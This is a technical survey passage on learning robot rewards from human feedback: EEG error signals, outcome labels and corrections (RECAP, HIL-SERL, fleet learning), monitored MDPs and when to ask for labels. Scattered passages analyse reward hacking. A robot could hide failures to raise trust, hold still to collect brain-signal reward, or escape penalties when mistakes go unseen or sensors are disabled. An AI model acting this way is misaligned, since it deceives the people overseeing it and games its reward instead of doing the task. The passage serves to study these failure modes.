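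The right signal for the reward depends on what the wearer wants. Energy use is closer to the true reward for someone who wants to walk further before she tires, while the wearer's own choice of settings is closer for someone who will leave the device at home if it feels wrong. Energy use changes little around the preferred hip settings, which suggests a compromise in which the engineer finds a range of settings that save about the same energy and the wearer picks from that range. Even a setting she picks may reduce her sense of controlling her own movements, which neither signal measures. Schäfer and colleagues' participants rated that sense at 0.80 out of 1 with the motors passive and at 0.49 with the assistance they had chosen.

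### Brain signals as a reward

Choosing or comparing settings takes the user's attention, but some of her reactions take no effort. When a person notices a mistake, electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp, can pick up a characteristic change called an *error-related potential*.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turned this response into a reward. They started from public EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot, which sometimes did something unexpected. A filter kept the slow frequencies, from 1 to 20 Hz, and a program cut the signal into two-second windows, each labelled as following an error or not. A small neural network learned to estimate the probability $p$ that a window contained an error response. For each person, the network trained on the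 other 11, so it needed no calibration session. The robot then received

$$r=1-p,$$

multiplied by a weight and added to its ordinary task reward.

The task was to move a can past four obstacles with a simulated arm. Late in training, policies with only the task reward, which was positive for success and negative for collisions, never succeeded. Policies with the added brain signal succeeded 39 per cent of the time, and those with a hand-designed reward for following a good path succeeded 54 per cent of the time.

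No one watched the simulated arm; the program replayed old recordings from people who had watched another robot do something else. A replayed signal would carry information about the arm only if the program played an error recording when the arm made an error, which requires a rule that already recognises errors. The description of the method does not include such a rule. The experiment suggests that a policy can learn with a signal of this form and quality added to its reward, but not that a person's live reactions would teach a robot what she wants.

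Decoding accuracy was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent, but at that accuracy most flags can be false when mistakes are rare. Suppose a decoder is right 80 per cent of the time, for both mistakes and sound actions, and the robot makes 10 mistakes in every 100 actions. The decoder flags 8 of the mistakes and 18 of the sound actions, so only 31 per cent of its flags are correct. Once training has cut the mistakes to 2 in 100, only about 8 per cent of its flags are correct. A policy can still learn from a mediocre decoder because a mistake remains four times as likely to be flagged as a sound action. But $p$ is a correct probability only when the robot's error rate matches the rate in the decoder's training data.

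The signal also depends on what the user sees and expects. It can't register a spill the user can't see behind a tray, and a surprising but useful action might trigger it. If the robot passes too close to the user's cup every day, she may still mind long after it has stopped surprising her.

### Faces, trust and mood

Other researchers have tried gestures and facial expressions as feedback. A frown is easy to record, but the person may be reacting to the robot, the task or something unrelated, such as a phone call. To validate a decoder of facial expressions, researchers could show people robot attempts with known scores and test whether the decoder recovers those scores from the faces of people it wasn't trained on.

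Trust needs a different test because more of it isn't always better. A user who trusts an unreliable robot will fail to step in when she should, and a robot rewarded for high trust could increase that trust by hiding its failures. An estimate of trust should therefore predict whether the user leaves the robot alone or takes over, and the designer should compare that behaviour with how often the robot fails.

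Moods are even harder to check. Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026), in *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, describe a factory robot that shares its workspace with a person. Their POMDP's state includes the worker's motivation and aggression, each on a three-level scale. The robot chooses whether to leave enough room for the worker's normal task, for outstretched arms, or for a fall. The researchers tested the model only in simulation, where the program sets the worker's mood. Such a test can show that the robot responds sensibly to a given mood, but not that a camera can detect one. A wrong estimate could leave someone with too little room, and to test how well the robot detects moods, researchers would need workers to report their own at the time.

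### Lowering the signal without helping the user

Suppose an exoskeleton learns to stiffen the knee so that the leg swings less. The motion sensors record smaller accelerations, and the estimated energy use falls, even if the wearer is straining against the device. Adding interaction torque to the reward would detect this, because she is pushing hard, but it would miss a setting that makes her tense her muscles to keep exactly in step with the motor. She would move smoothly and push against the device very little, though a breath measurement would show that she was working harder.

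How researchers check the result therefore matters. Monteiro and colleagues compared the final settings using the same two signals that the optimizer had improved, so their figures would look good whether the wearer's effort had fallen or the optimizer had exploited an error in the estimate. Ramadurai and colleagues describe a more convincing test, in which an optimizer adjusted an exoskeleton to make foot pressure more symmetrical. The researchers then measured energy use from the breath, and eight people used 15 per cent less than under standard conditions.

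Brain signals invite a simpler trick, which is to do very little. In a second study, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed the reward to

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,(0.5-p),$$

so that an uncertain decoder adds nothing. A robot that holds still may never surprise anyone. If $p$ stays at 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, it collects 0.15 points at every step, or 150 points over 1,000 steps, without touching the object.

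The results fit this picture, although they again come from replayed recordings and a simulated arm. A weight of 0.3 raised success from 22 per cent without any brain signal to 37 per cent, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 14 per cent. The heaviest weight also gave the fewest collisions, an average of 1.9 compared with 2.5. Kim and colleagues describe this as overly cautious behaviour that might suit risky settings, but the spread in collisions was several times larger than the difference, so the gain in safety is doubtful. In the earlier study the heaviest weight, 0.7, worked best, so a designer can't carry a safe weight over from one task to another. She also has to count finished tasks separately, because the decoded disapproval may keep falling while the robot learns to leave the can where it is.

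## Learning during deployment from outcome labels and corrections

A supervisor watching a robot work can give clearer feedback than a frown or a brain signal. She can record whether an attempt succeeded after it ends (an *outcome label*), and she can temporarily take over the controls during an attempt (a *correction*). One label may cover several minutes of movement, and neither kind of feedback specifies the reward.

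### What a label, a correction and a takeover reveal

An outcome label gives the result of an attempt but not its cause. *π\*0.6* (2025), an announcement by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot that grasps a portafilter, the handled basket of an espresso machine, at the wrong angle and then struggles to insert it. The failure appears during the insertion, but the mistake was in the grasp. Working out which action caused the failure is called *credit assignment*.

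A correction suggests that, in this state, the person's action $a_H$ leads to a higher return than the action $a_R$ that the robot was about to take:

$$Q(s,a_H)>Q(s,a_R).$$

A person's correction doesn't show how much better her action is than the robot's, or why. If she turns a cup upright, she may want to avoid a spill or only to make the cup easier to set down. Her action may also be far from the best one available.

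The moment of takeover is evidence about what came just before it. In an invented example, 10 per cent of a robot's five-second stretches go badly, and the supervisor takes over after 30 per cent of the bad ones and 2 per cent of the good ones. After a takeover, the probability that the preceding stretch was bad is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.3}{0.1\times0.3+0.9\times0.02}\approx0.63.$$

If she doesn't take over, the probability falls only from 10 to about 7 per cent. If she watches four robots and takes over a quarter as often in both cases, a takeover is as informative as before, but the absence of one lowers the probability only to 9.4 per cent. She also needs time to react, so the mistake may have happened before the last few seconds, and she can't react to mistakes that are hidden from her.

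### RECAP turns a label into a reward

RECAP, which Physical Intelligence announced in November 2025, learns from both labels and corrections. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π\*0.6*, describe it in detail. The policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. After an initial round of imitation, each round of RECAP has three steps:

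1. **Collect.** The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt. In some attempts an expert also takes over to correct mistakes.
2. **Evaluate.** A second network, the value function, learns to predict how attempts turn out.
3. **Retrain.** The policy learns from all the data, with a note on each action that indicates whether it was better than expected.

For an attempt that ends at step $T$, the reward is

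$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t=T \text{ and the attempt succeeded}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t=T \text{ and it failed}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The return from step $t$ is therefore $-(T-t)$ if the episode succeeds, and lower by $C_{\text{fail}}$ if it fails. The penalty has to be large because, if it were only 10, dropping the cup after five steps would score −15, which is higher than the −20 for a success that takes 20 steps.

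The value function receives the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$, and spreads its prediction over 201 ranges of possible return. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t H\bigl(R_t^B,\;p_\phi(V\mid o_t,\ell)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $R_t^B$ is the range that contains the actual return from step $t$ to the end, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gave that range a high probability. The mean of the predicted distribution is the value $V(o_t,\ell)$. The *advantage* of an action then measures how much better things went over the next $N$ steps than the value function had predicted:

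$$A(o_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1}r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})\Bigr]-V(o_t).$$

### One failed espresso, step by step

In this invented example, an attempt has four phases of five steps each, and $C_{\text{fail}}$ is 100. With $k$ steps left and a probability $p$ of success, the value is $-k-100(1-p)$. At the start, 80 per cent of attempts succeed, so the value is $-20-20=-40$. After a crooked grasp, with ten steps left, only 30 per cent succeed, so the value is $-10-70=-80$. The attempt considered here has a crooked grasp and fails.

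| Phase | Value before | Reward | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | −40 | −5 | −35 | 0 |
| Crooked grasp | −35 | −5 | −80 | −50 |
| Carry | −80 | −5 | −75 | 0 |
| Failed insertion | −75 | −105 | 0 | −30 |

The grasp accounts for most of the negative advantage, although the label arrived ten steps later. The intermediate values cancel, so the advantages sum to the actual return of −120 minus the predicted return of −40, which is −80.

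If the insertion had succeeded by luck, its advantage would have been +70, but the grasp's advantage would still have been −50, because it comes from the labels of other attempts that looked similar at that point. Scoring the earlier steps therefore requires a value function trained on many attempts as well as the attempt's own label.

That value function also needs images that show the mistake. Suppose the gripper hides the angle of the portafilter, so that straight and crooked grasps look alike. The value after the grasp is then −30 whatever the angle, so the grasp gets an advantage of 0 and the insertion gets the full −80. Training would discourage the way the robot inserted the portafilter, even if the insertion was good.

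### From advantages to a better policy

RECAP reduces each advantage to a yes-or-no indicator,

$$I_t=\mathbb{1}\bigl[A(o_t,a_t)>\epsilon_\ell\bigr],$$

and adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's text input. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, both with and without this note:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,\ell)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid I_t,o_t,\ell)\bigr].$$

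The factor $\alpha$ weights the second term, but in practice the program randomly leaves out the note instead of tuning $\alpha$. During deployment the input always includes "Advantage: positive". In the espresso example, suppose one grasp in six is crooked and 90 per cent of attempts with a straight grasp succeed, which gives the overall 80 per cent. A straight grasp then has an advantage of +10. With a threshold of −5, only straight grasps count as positive, and a policy that learned to make only straight grasps would succeed 90 per cent of the time.

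The theory behind this step defines an improved policy

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o,\ell)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid I,o,\ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o,\ell)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of behaviour in the data and $I$ means that the action is an improvement. With $\beta=1$, the first factor cancels and the result is the policy conditioned on a positive advantage. A larger $\beta$ favours such actions more strongly but can produce aggressive movements.

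Amin and colleagues equate the fraction in brackets with the probability that the action is an improvement. By Bayes' rule, the fraction is actually that probability divided by the overall share of improving actions in the same situation. The divisor is the same for every action, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, and the formula still holds.

The threshold is a bigger problem. The paper describes setting $\epsilon_\ell$ during pre-training at the 30th percentile of predicted *values*. Taken literally, this would count most actions as positive, because values are negative and advantages average about zero. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt RECAP for a comparison and set the threshold so that 30 per cent of steps had a positive advantage, which is a more sensible reading.

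RECAP marks every correction as positive without applying the threshold. Amin and colleagues chose this deliberately, though they acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over disrupts the attempt. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own attempts for the rest.

### What RECAP achieved

A two-armed robot was tested on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso. The performance measures are the success rate and *throughput*, the number of successes per hour, which also increases with speed.

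| Task | Data in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up 50% over two rounds |
| Boxes | 600 attempts alone, 360 with takeovers | Throughput fell in round one, then doubled in round two |
| One T-shirt, collar centred and facing up | 600 attempts | 97% success after two rounds |

Robot data more than doubled throughput and cut the failure rate by about half on espresso and a more varied set of laundry, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations for the task. Final success rates were above 90 per cent on everything except the varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours, which is good evidence of endurance but isn't a measure of success rate.

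The company's announcement makes a larger claim for espresso, that the success rate also more than doubled. These claims are inconsistent, because if the success rate more than doubled to reach at least 90 per cent, failures must have fallen more than fivefold. The paper's more modest figure is safer to use.

### HIL-SERL: learning while the person steers

RECAP collects a batch of attempts and then retrains. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier system, HIL-SERL, which updates the policy while the robot practises and trains a separate policy for each task.

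A person first steers the robot for about five minutes to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These examples train a success classifier, which supplies the reward and is usually more than 95 per cent accurate on test data. The person then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During practice, she watches the robot and takes over with a hand-held controller whenever it gets stuck or is about to make a mistake.

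The program stores her corrections in two places, among the demonstrations and among the robot's own experience, but stores the robot's actions only in the second. Each training batch draws half its data from each store, so corrections have more influence than their share of the total would give them. They don't automatically count as good, however. A critic network estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ of each action by matching it to

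$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\bigl[Q(s',a')\bigr],$$

the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy would do next. The policy then shifts towards actions with a high estimated return, whoever first tried them.

The table compares HIL-SERL with imitation from the same amount of human data. The last two columns give the average time per attempt.

| Task | Training | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time, imitation | Time, HIL-SERL |
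|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card into slot | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| USB plug, grasp and insert | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Top panel of a shelf | 1 h | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Car dashboard, two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Timing belt, two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

Six other tests also reached 100 per cent success, including assembly of the whole shelf, which succeeded in all ten trials. The abstract gives training times of 1 to 2.5 hours, but the timing belt took six hours.

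Takeovers become rarer as training proceeds. This is encouraging, but it isn't an independent measure of progress, because the procedure has the operator step in often at first and then gradually hold back. An operator who did this would produce the same trend even if the policy had stopped improving. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a study of similar methods on five real tasks, avoids this problem by tracking interventions during learning and also testing the final policies with no human help.

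### Learning While Deploying: one policy for sixteen robots

Wang and colleagues extended online learning to a fleet of sixteen two-armed robots that shared one policy. The robots restocked groceries, packed shoes and prepared tea, juice and cocktails. Data from every attempt went into a shared dataset, and the robots regularly received an updated policy. The reward was 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9999 per step. At 30 steps a second, a success four minutes away had a discounted value of about 0.49, so the robot still gained by working faster.

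LWD starts training from recordings, in which the same situation may have led to very different results. Suppose half the recorded actions in a situation are worth 0.9 and half are worth 0.3. Averaging them gives the situation a value of 0.6, although good actions are available. LWD instead learns the whole distribution of values and uses a high quantile, such as the 60th percentile, which is 0.9 in this example. When the distribution is more spread out, LWD uses a lower quantile to avoid overestimating the value.

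The policy then aims for the distribution

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\bigl(Q(s,a)/\lambda\bigr),$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the policy trained on demonstrations. This is the same exponential tilt that made wrong-drawer openings more common in CriticHack, so a mistake in the labels would spread in the same way. With the study's $\lambda=2$ and values between 0 and 1, the best action gains at most a factor of $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ over the worst. That is a mild preference, but the policy makes about 240 such choices in a four-minute task.

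The paper confirms the often-quoted rise from 0.88 to 0.95. It took four hours, or about 60 robot-hours.

| Method | Groceries | Long tasks | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger (imitates corrections) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, rebuilt for eight tasks | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LWD before deployment | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LWD after four hours | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

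Nearly all of the final gain came from the long tasks. The abstract wrongly describes the 0.95 as a success rate. Groceries are scored as success or failure, but for the long tasks trained raters score each stage 1, 0.5 or 0 and take the average. A robot that completed each of six stages with an independent probability of 0.9 would average 0.9 but finish the whole task only 53 per cent of the time. The paper also doesn't report the number of evaluation trials, so it's hard to judge how much of a seven-point difference could be chance.

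### When a rescue hides the mistake

Labels and corrections can interfere with each other. In the espresso example, suppose a supervisor takes over after every crooked grasp and finishes the job in 20 steps. These attempts all get a success label, and the return after a crooked grasp becomes −20, the same as the value after a straight one. A value function trained on these attempts predicts −25 before any grasp, so both kinds of grasp have an advantage of 0. With the threshold of −5, the crooked grasp then counts as positive too.

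RECAP's value function is prone to this error because it learns from the rest of the attempt as it happened, including the rescue. Amin and colleagues always collect some attempts without any takeover, which counteract the error. HIL-SERL should be less prone to it in principle, because its critic values the next state by what the policy would do there, not by what the person did. Luo and colleagues still warn operators against repeatedly giving long corrections that lead to success, because these inflate the estimated values, especially early in training.

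Wang and colleagues found that adding up rewards over many steps helped when they trained on recordings but worked less well during deployment. They suggest that the longer sums more often spanned a takeover and so mixed the robot's behaviour with the person's.

The reward could penalise the behaviour that precedes a takeover, though none of the three systems does this. A fixed penalty would sometimes punish good behaviour, since 37 per cent of takeovers in the earlier example followed a stretch that was going well. The robot would also score higher whenever the supervisor failed to notice a mistake, which would again reward it for hiding what it does.

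### Counting the people

All three systems improve with practice, but none of them practises alone. The table counts the human help in each.

| | RECAP (boxes) | HIL-SERL (one task) | LWD (eight tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | Demonstrations of the task, after large-scale pre-training | 1,200 classifier examples, 20–30 demonstrations | 525 hours of human-guided recordings |
| Outcome labels | 1,920, one per attempt | None during practice; the classifier decides | About 800 |
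| Takeovers | In 720 attempts | Frequent at first, then fewer | As needed; no count published |
| Resets | By people | Scripted or by hand | No account published |
| Attendants | An expert for attempts with takeovers | One operator throughout | No number published |

The figure of 800 labels is an estimate, based on half of the 1,604 attempts that the same 16 robots made in a separate eight-hour run. The 525 hours consist of 337 hours of demonstrations and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. The four hours of deployment were the last stage of a long project, and people had already guided nearly nine times as many hours of recording as the fleet then added.

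In RECAP's evaluations, raters check several criteria for each attempt, such as whether a box is damaged and whether the stack is stable, and combine them into one success label. Robots that score their own practice could save much of this labeling, though someone still has to check their scores.

### Reward, corrections or simply more data?

The gains depend partly on how the algorithm uses the labels, not just on having more data. Amin and colleagues trained two other reward-based methods on RECAP's laundry data. Neither improved much on the policy trained from demonstrations, and RECAP's throughput was far higher. When Wang and colleagues replaced the distribution of values with a single number, four hours of deployment raised the average score from 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.88 to 0.95 for the full method.

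The robot's own attempts matter as well. RECAP did worse on T-shirts and shorts when the researchers left these attempts out and kept the demonstrations and corrections. Corrections aren't always necessary, since the policy improved on the same task over two rounds of practice without any. But its success rate was already close to the maximum and most of the gain was in speed, so this result is weak evidence about whether a robot that often fails could improve without corrections.

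The contribution of corrections is harder to measure. Luo and colleagues consider them crucial for tasks that are hard to learn from scratch, which is plausible because a robot that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. But their comparison with imitation doesn't isolate the effect of corrections, because both methods had the same amount of human data and only HIL-SERL also had hours of practice and a reward. Amin and colleagues don't report what happens when only the corrections are removed for the box and espresso tasks, and neither do Wang and colleagues for their fleet.

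LWD's final score was higher than RECAP's, but the difference could similarly come from a better algorithm, from corrections or from having more failures to learn from. RECAP had about 120 robot-hours of new attempts, twice as many as LWD, but no corrections and none of the 316 hours of older attempts and deliberate failures that LWD used. It still beat LWD's pre-deployment version at making tea (0.84 to 0.72) and juice (0.82 to 0.74).

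A cleaner test would vary one of these at a time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) partly does this by varying fleet size, up to 96 robots, while holding each robot's practice time fixed and adding no expert corrections. This separates the effect of more experience from that of corrections, although a larger fleet may also bring more varied experience.

### Do corrections teach the operator's habits?

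People who steer a robot arm with a controller tend to be slow and cautious, and each has their own style, so a robot that copies their corrections may learn these habits too. Physical Intelligence notes that corrections are limited by how well a person chooses when to step in and how well they then act. Operators may also contradict each other. In the fleet study, imitating corrections left the juice score at 0.66 and lowered the tea score from 0.64 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues suspect that inconsistent corrections explain these results, though a drop that small could be chance.

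The usual reply is that reinforcement learning treats a correction as something to try, not as the right answer, so if the robot finds a faster way to succeed, the critic will learn to score it higher. HIL-SERL's results support this. Its policies averaged 1.8 times the speed of policies that imitated the same amount of human data, and fitted the shelf's top panel in 2.4 seconds instead of 8.9. The reply is weaker for RECAP, which labels even clumsy corrections as positive. Amin and colleagues say that the learned advantage could be used to grade corrections too, but leave this for later work.

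When the reward is incomplete, grading corrections by it can train away behaviour the operator intended. Suppose an operator always steers a full cup around a laptop. If the label records only whether the cup arrived, her detour counts only as a delay, and training will replace it with the direct route over the keyboard. RECAP would at least keep the detour among its positive examples. An engineer who wants any of these systems to keep the cup away from the laptop should include that requirement in the label, for instance by having the labeller fail every attempt in which the cup passes over the laptop.

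## Deciding when to ask for feedback

Robots that learn from labels and corrections need someone to label their attempts or watch them work. In an ordinary workplace that person has other things to do, so many attempts end without feedback. The robot therefore has to decide when it is worth interrupting someone to find out whether an attempt succeeded.

### A reward that counts even when nobody shows it

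Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, describe a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors in the home. If it spills water while the owner is out, it receives no penalty, but the spill is just as bad. They model this with two linked processes:

- The *environment* has states, actions and rewards $r^E_t$, as in any Markov decision process.
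- The *monitor* has its own states, actions and rewards $r^M_t$. Its state might be whether the owner is home, its action a request for her to look, and its reward the cost of interrupting her.

The monitor determines what the robot receives in place of the environment's reward:

$$\hat r^E_t=\begin{cases} r^E_t & \text{if the monitor shows the reward}\\ \bot & \text{if it withholds the reward.}\end{cases}$$

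The symbol $\bot$ means that no number arrived. The robot's goal is still to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\,(r^E_t+r^M_t)\Bigr],$$

which contains the true reward $r^E_t$, whether or not the robot received it. This model is a *monitored Markov decision process*, or Mon-MDP. Under this objective, a robot can't avoid the penalty for a spill by disabling the sensor that would detect it.

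The formula for $\hat r^E_t$ and the algorithms below assume that any reward the monitor shows is correct, although the original definition also allows for mistakes. This assumption fails when a person misjudges a peg because of a poor camera angle.

A sparse reward differs from an unobserved one because the robot still receives a number at every step. That number is usually zero, which means that the step earned nothing, whereas a $\bot$ leaves the step's reward unknown. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) distinguish Mon-MDPs, where the reward may be hidden, from POMDPs, where only the state may be. A robot has both a hidden state and a hidden reward when its camera can't show whether a peg is seated and its supervisor is often away.

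Treating a withheld reward as zero can teach a robot to ask for feedback unnecessarily. In a simulation from the 2025 preprint of the same work, Mohammedalamen and Bowling gave a robot 1 point for watering a dry plant and deducted 0.2 points each time it asked to see its reward. If withheld rewards count as zero, watering appears to be worth 0.8 points with a request and nothing without one. The robot trained this way never stopped asking. A second robot, which discarded every step without a visible reward, learned to ask whenever it watered. A third learned a reward model from the visible rewards, used it to fill in the missing ones, and soon stopped asking.

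### Why optimism fails

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a rule for trying new actions. A common rule is *optimism*, under which the robot assigns a high value to every untried action and lowers it if the reward is disappointing. If the robot never observes the reward, it never lowers the value, and the action stays attractive forever.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin near the robot and a large coin at the far end. The robot can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which loses it points. Both coins start with the same high estimate, so an optimistic robot takes the nearer one, learns nothing and takes it again next time. It never presses the button, because it expects only to lose points by doing so.

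Their replacement strategy chooses where to explore without using reward estimates at all. At each step $t$, the program finds the combination of state and action that the robot has tried least often, and calls it the goal $g$. These combinations include the monitor's states and actions, so pressing the button is one of the things to try. The program then computes

$$\beta_t=\frac{\ln t}{N_t(g)},$$

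where $N_t(g)$ is the number of times the robot has tried $g$. If $\beta_t$ exceeds a fixed threshold, the robot heads for $g$. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated return. With a threshold of 1, it must have tried every combination 7 times by step 1,000, but only 14 times by step 1,000,000, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time.

To reach the goal quickly, the robot learns a *successor function* for each possible goal:

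$$S_g(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,\mathbb{1}[(s_k,a_k)=g]\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Bigr].$$

This is an ordinary value function for a reward of 1 whenever the robot reaches $g$. The robot can always check whether it has reached $g$, so this reward is never hidden.

Parisi and colleagues tested the strategy in small grid worlds with coins, quicksand and toxic clouds, using five monitors. One randomly hid non-zero rewards half the time. The others required the robot to accept a penalty, press a button, find an available expert or complete a sequence of actions to see rewards. Over 100 runs of each combination of world and monitor, only their method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every combination. Optimism worked perfectly in predictable worlds with visible rewards, but hiding rewards at random was enough to make it fail.

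### When some rewards can never be seen

The proof that this strategy finds the best policy assumes that every reward is visible under some circumstances, which often isn't true. For instance, if the owner never visits the cellar, no amount of exploration will reveal whether the robot cleans it well.

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, aim for the best policy under a worst-case assumption. Consider all the problems that match the real one except in the rewards the robot can never see. In the worst of them, $M_\downarrow$, each of those rewards has its lowest possible value. A policy is *minimax-optimal* if it is the best policy for that worst case:

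$$\pi_\downarrow\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{M_\downarrow}.$$

In their illustration, one path leads to a snake and another to gold bars. A third leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the robot can never see which. The minimax-optimal policy takes the gold, even if the treasure is there. If the robot can see every reward, the minimax-optimal policy is the best policy.

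Their algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, learns a model of the environment and the monitor, and plans with it. It combines three rules:

1. **Add a bonus for uncertainty.** Each estimate gets a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. For the environment's rewards, $N$ counts only the times the monitor showed the reward.
2. **Assume the worst about rewards never seen.** Such a reward gets its lowest possible value. With a bonus instead, the robot would pursue it for ever.
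3. **Set aside some episodes for looking.** The second rule alone would also discourage the robot from investigating rewards that are merely hard to see. In some episodes the robot therefore ignores the task and tries to make unseen rewards visible.

In the looking episodes, the program uses an upper limit on the probability that another try will reveal the reward. After $n$ unsuccessful tries, the limit is

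$$1-e^{-c/n},$$

where $c$ sets how cautious the program is about giving up. With $c=3$, the limit is 95 per cent after one try, 26 per cent after ten and 3 per cent after a hundred. The search therefore fades without ever stopping completely.

Kazemipour and colleagues also prove a limit on how many steps the robot can spend following a policy clearly worse than the minimax-optimal one. The limit is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If a supervisor responds to only 5 per cent of requests, the limit is 20 times what it would be if she always responded.

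They tested this in a grid world where some cells carried a penalty of 10 points that the robot could never see. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid those cells, even when the monitor showed the other rewards only 5 per cent of the time. The 2024 strategy kept visiting them because it had started with random estimates of their rewards and nothing corrected those estimates. Starting with low estimates would have fixed this in the long run. Monitored MBIE-EB needed 30 per cent fewer steps on average when it received a correct model of the monitor in advance. It did better than the 2024 strategy on 43 of 48 benchmark problems and about equally well on the other five.

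Both algorithms keep a separate count for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. A neural network can instead generalise from situations where rewards are visible to similar ones where they are hidden. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling showed rewards only in the left half of a room, their robot learned to water plants in both halves. It also watered cacti, which stood only in the right half, about as often as the other plants, although each watering carried a hidden penalty of one point.

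To discourage such guesses, they trained 500 reward models and optimised the policy for the most pessimistic model in a random sample of them. In a test with unfamiliar plants, the cautious robot watered one unfamiliar type about a fifth as often as the original robot, while continuing to water the familiar plants. This caution could also be a mistake, since some unfamiliar plants may need water. All of these experiments used small simulated worlds, so they show how the algorithms behave but not how well they would work on a real robot.

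### What ten labels are worth

To see when a label is worth requesting, suppose a robot has two ways to grasp a part. Grasp A succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Grasp B's success rate is either 90 or 30 per cent, with equal probability. Only a person can tell whether a grasp succeeded.

On average, B succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so without labels the robot should keep to A. An optimistic robot would assume B succeeds 90 per cent of the time, choose it, and never find out if that assumption was wrong.

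Now suppose a person labels ten trials of B. Her time costs as much as 5 successful grasps are worth, and trying B instead of A loses $10\times(0.7-0.6)=1$ success on average. If the labels settle which kind of grasp B is, the robot switches to B half the time and gains 0.2 successes per attempt when it does. The average gain is 0.1 per attempt, so the labels pay for themselves after

$$\frac{5+1}{0.5\times0.2}=60$$

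further attempts.

After ten trials, the best rule is to switch to B if at least seven succeeded. This rule is wrong about 1 per cent of the time in either case, which raises the break-even point only to about 62 attempts.

Fewer labels can be better if the robot won't use the result for long. With three labelled trials, the robot should switch only if all three succeed. For a run of 100 attempts, including the trials, three labels yield an average net gain of 4.7 successes, compared with 2.7 for ten. For a run of 1,000 attempts, three labels yield about 65 and ten yield about 90. A factory that changes the part every 50 attempts shouldn't buy ten labels at this price.

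### Triggers for real robots

An engineer rarely has such clean probabilities, so real robots use simpler triggers. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes takeovers that a person initiates, which require her to watch, from requests that the robot initiates. Three kinds of signal commonly trigger a request:

- **Uncertainty.** ThriftyDAgger trains several copies of the policy and asks for help when they disagree about what to do. Diff-DAgger asks when the proposed action fits poorly with what the policy learned in training.
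- **Predicted failure.** ThriftyDAgger also asks when the estimated probability of completing the task is low. SAFE calculates a failure score from the policy's internal features.
- **Stalled progress.** The robot asks when it has stopped moving or its progress score has stopped rising.

A monitor that uses a policy's internal features can detect a coming failure before it is visible in the scene. However, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* notes that engineers must refit the monitor for each policy. This is inconvenient for a robot that keeps learning, because every update changes the policy.

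### Reward-DAgger: a frozen score that calls for help

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, avoid this refitting by using Robometer's progress score, which depends on the video and the instruction rather than on the policy. The score $\phi_t$ triggers a request in two cases:

1. **A drop.** Over the last 75 steps, the score has fallen almost continuously and is at least 0.05 below its highest point.
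2. **A plateau.** Over the last 225 steps, the score shows no upward trend.

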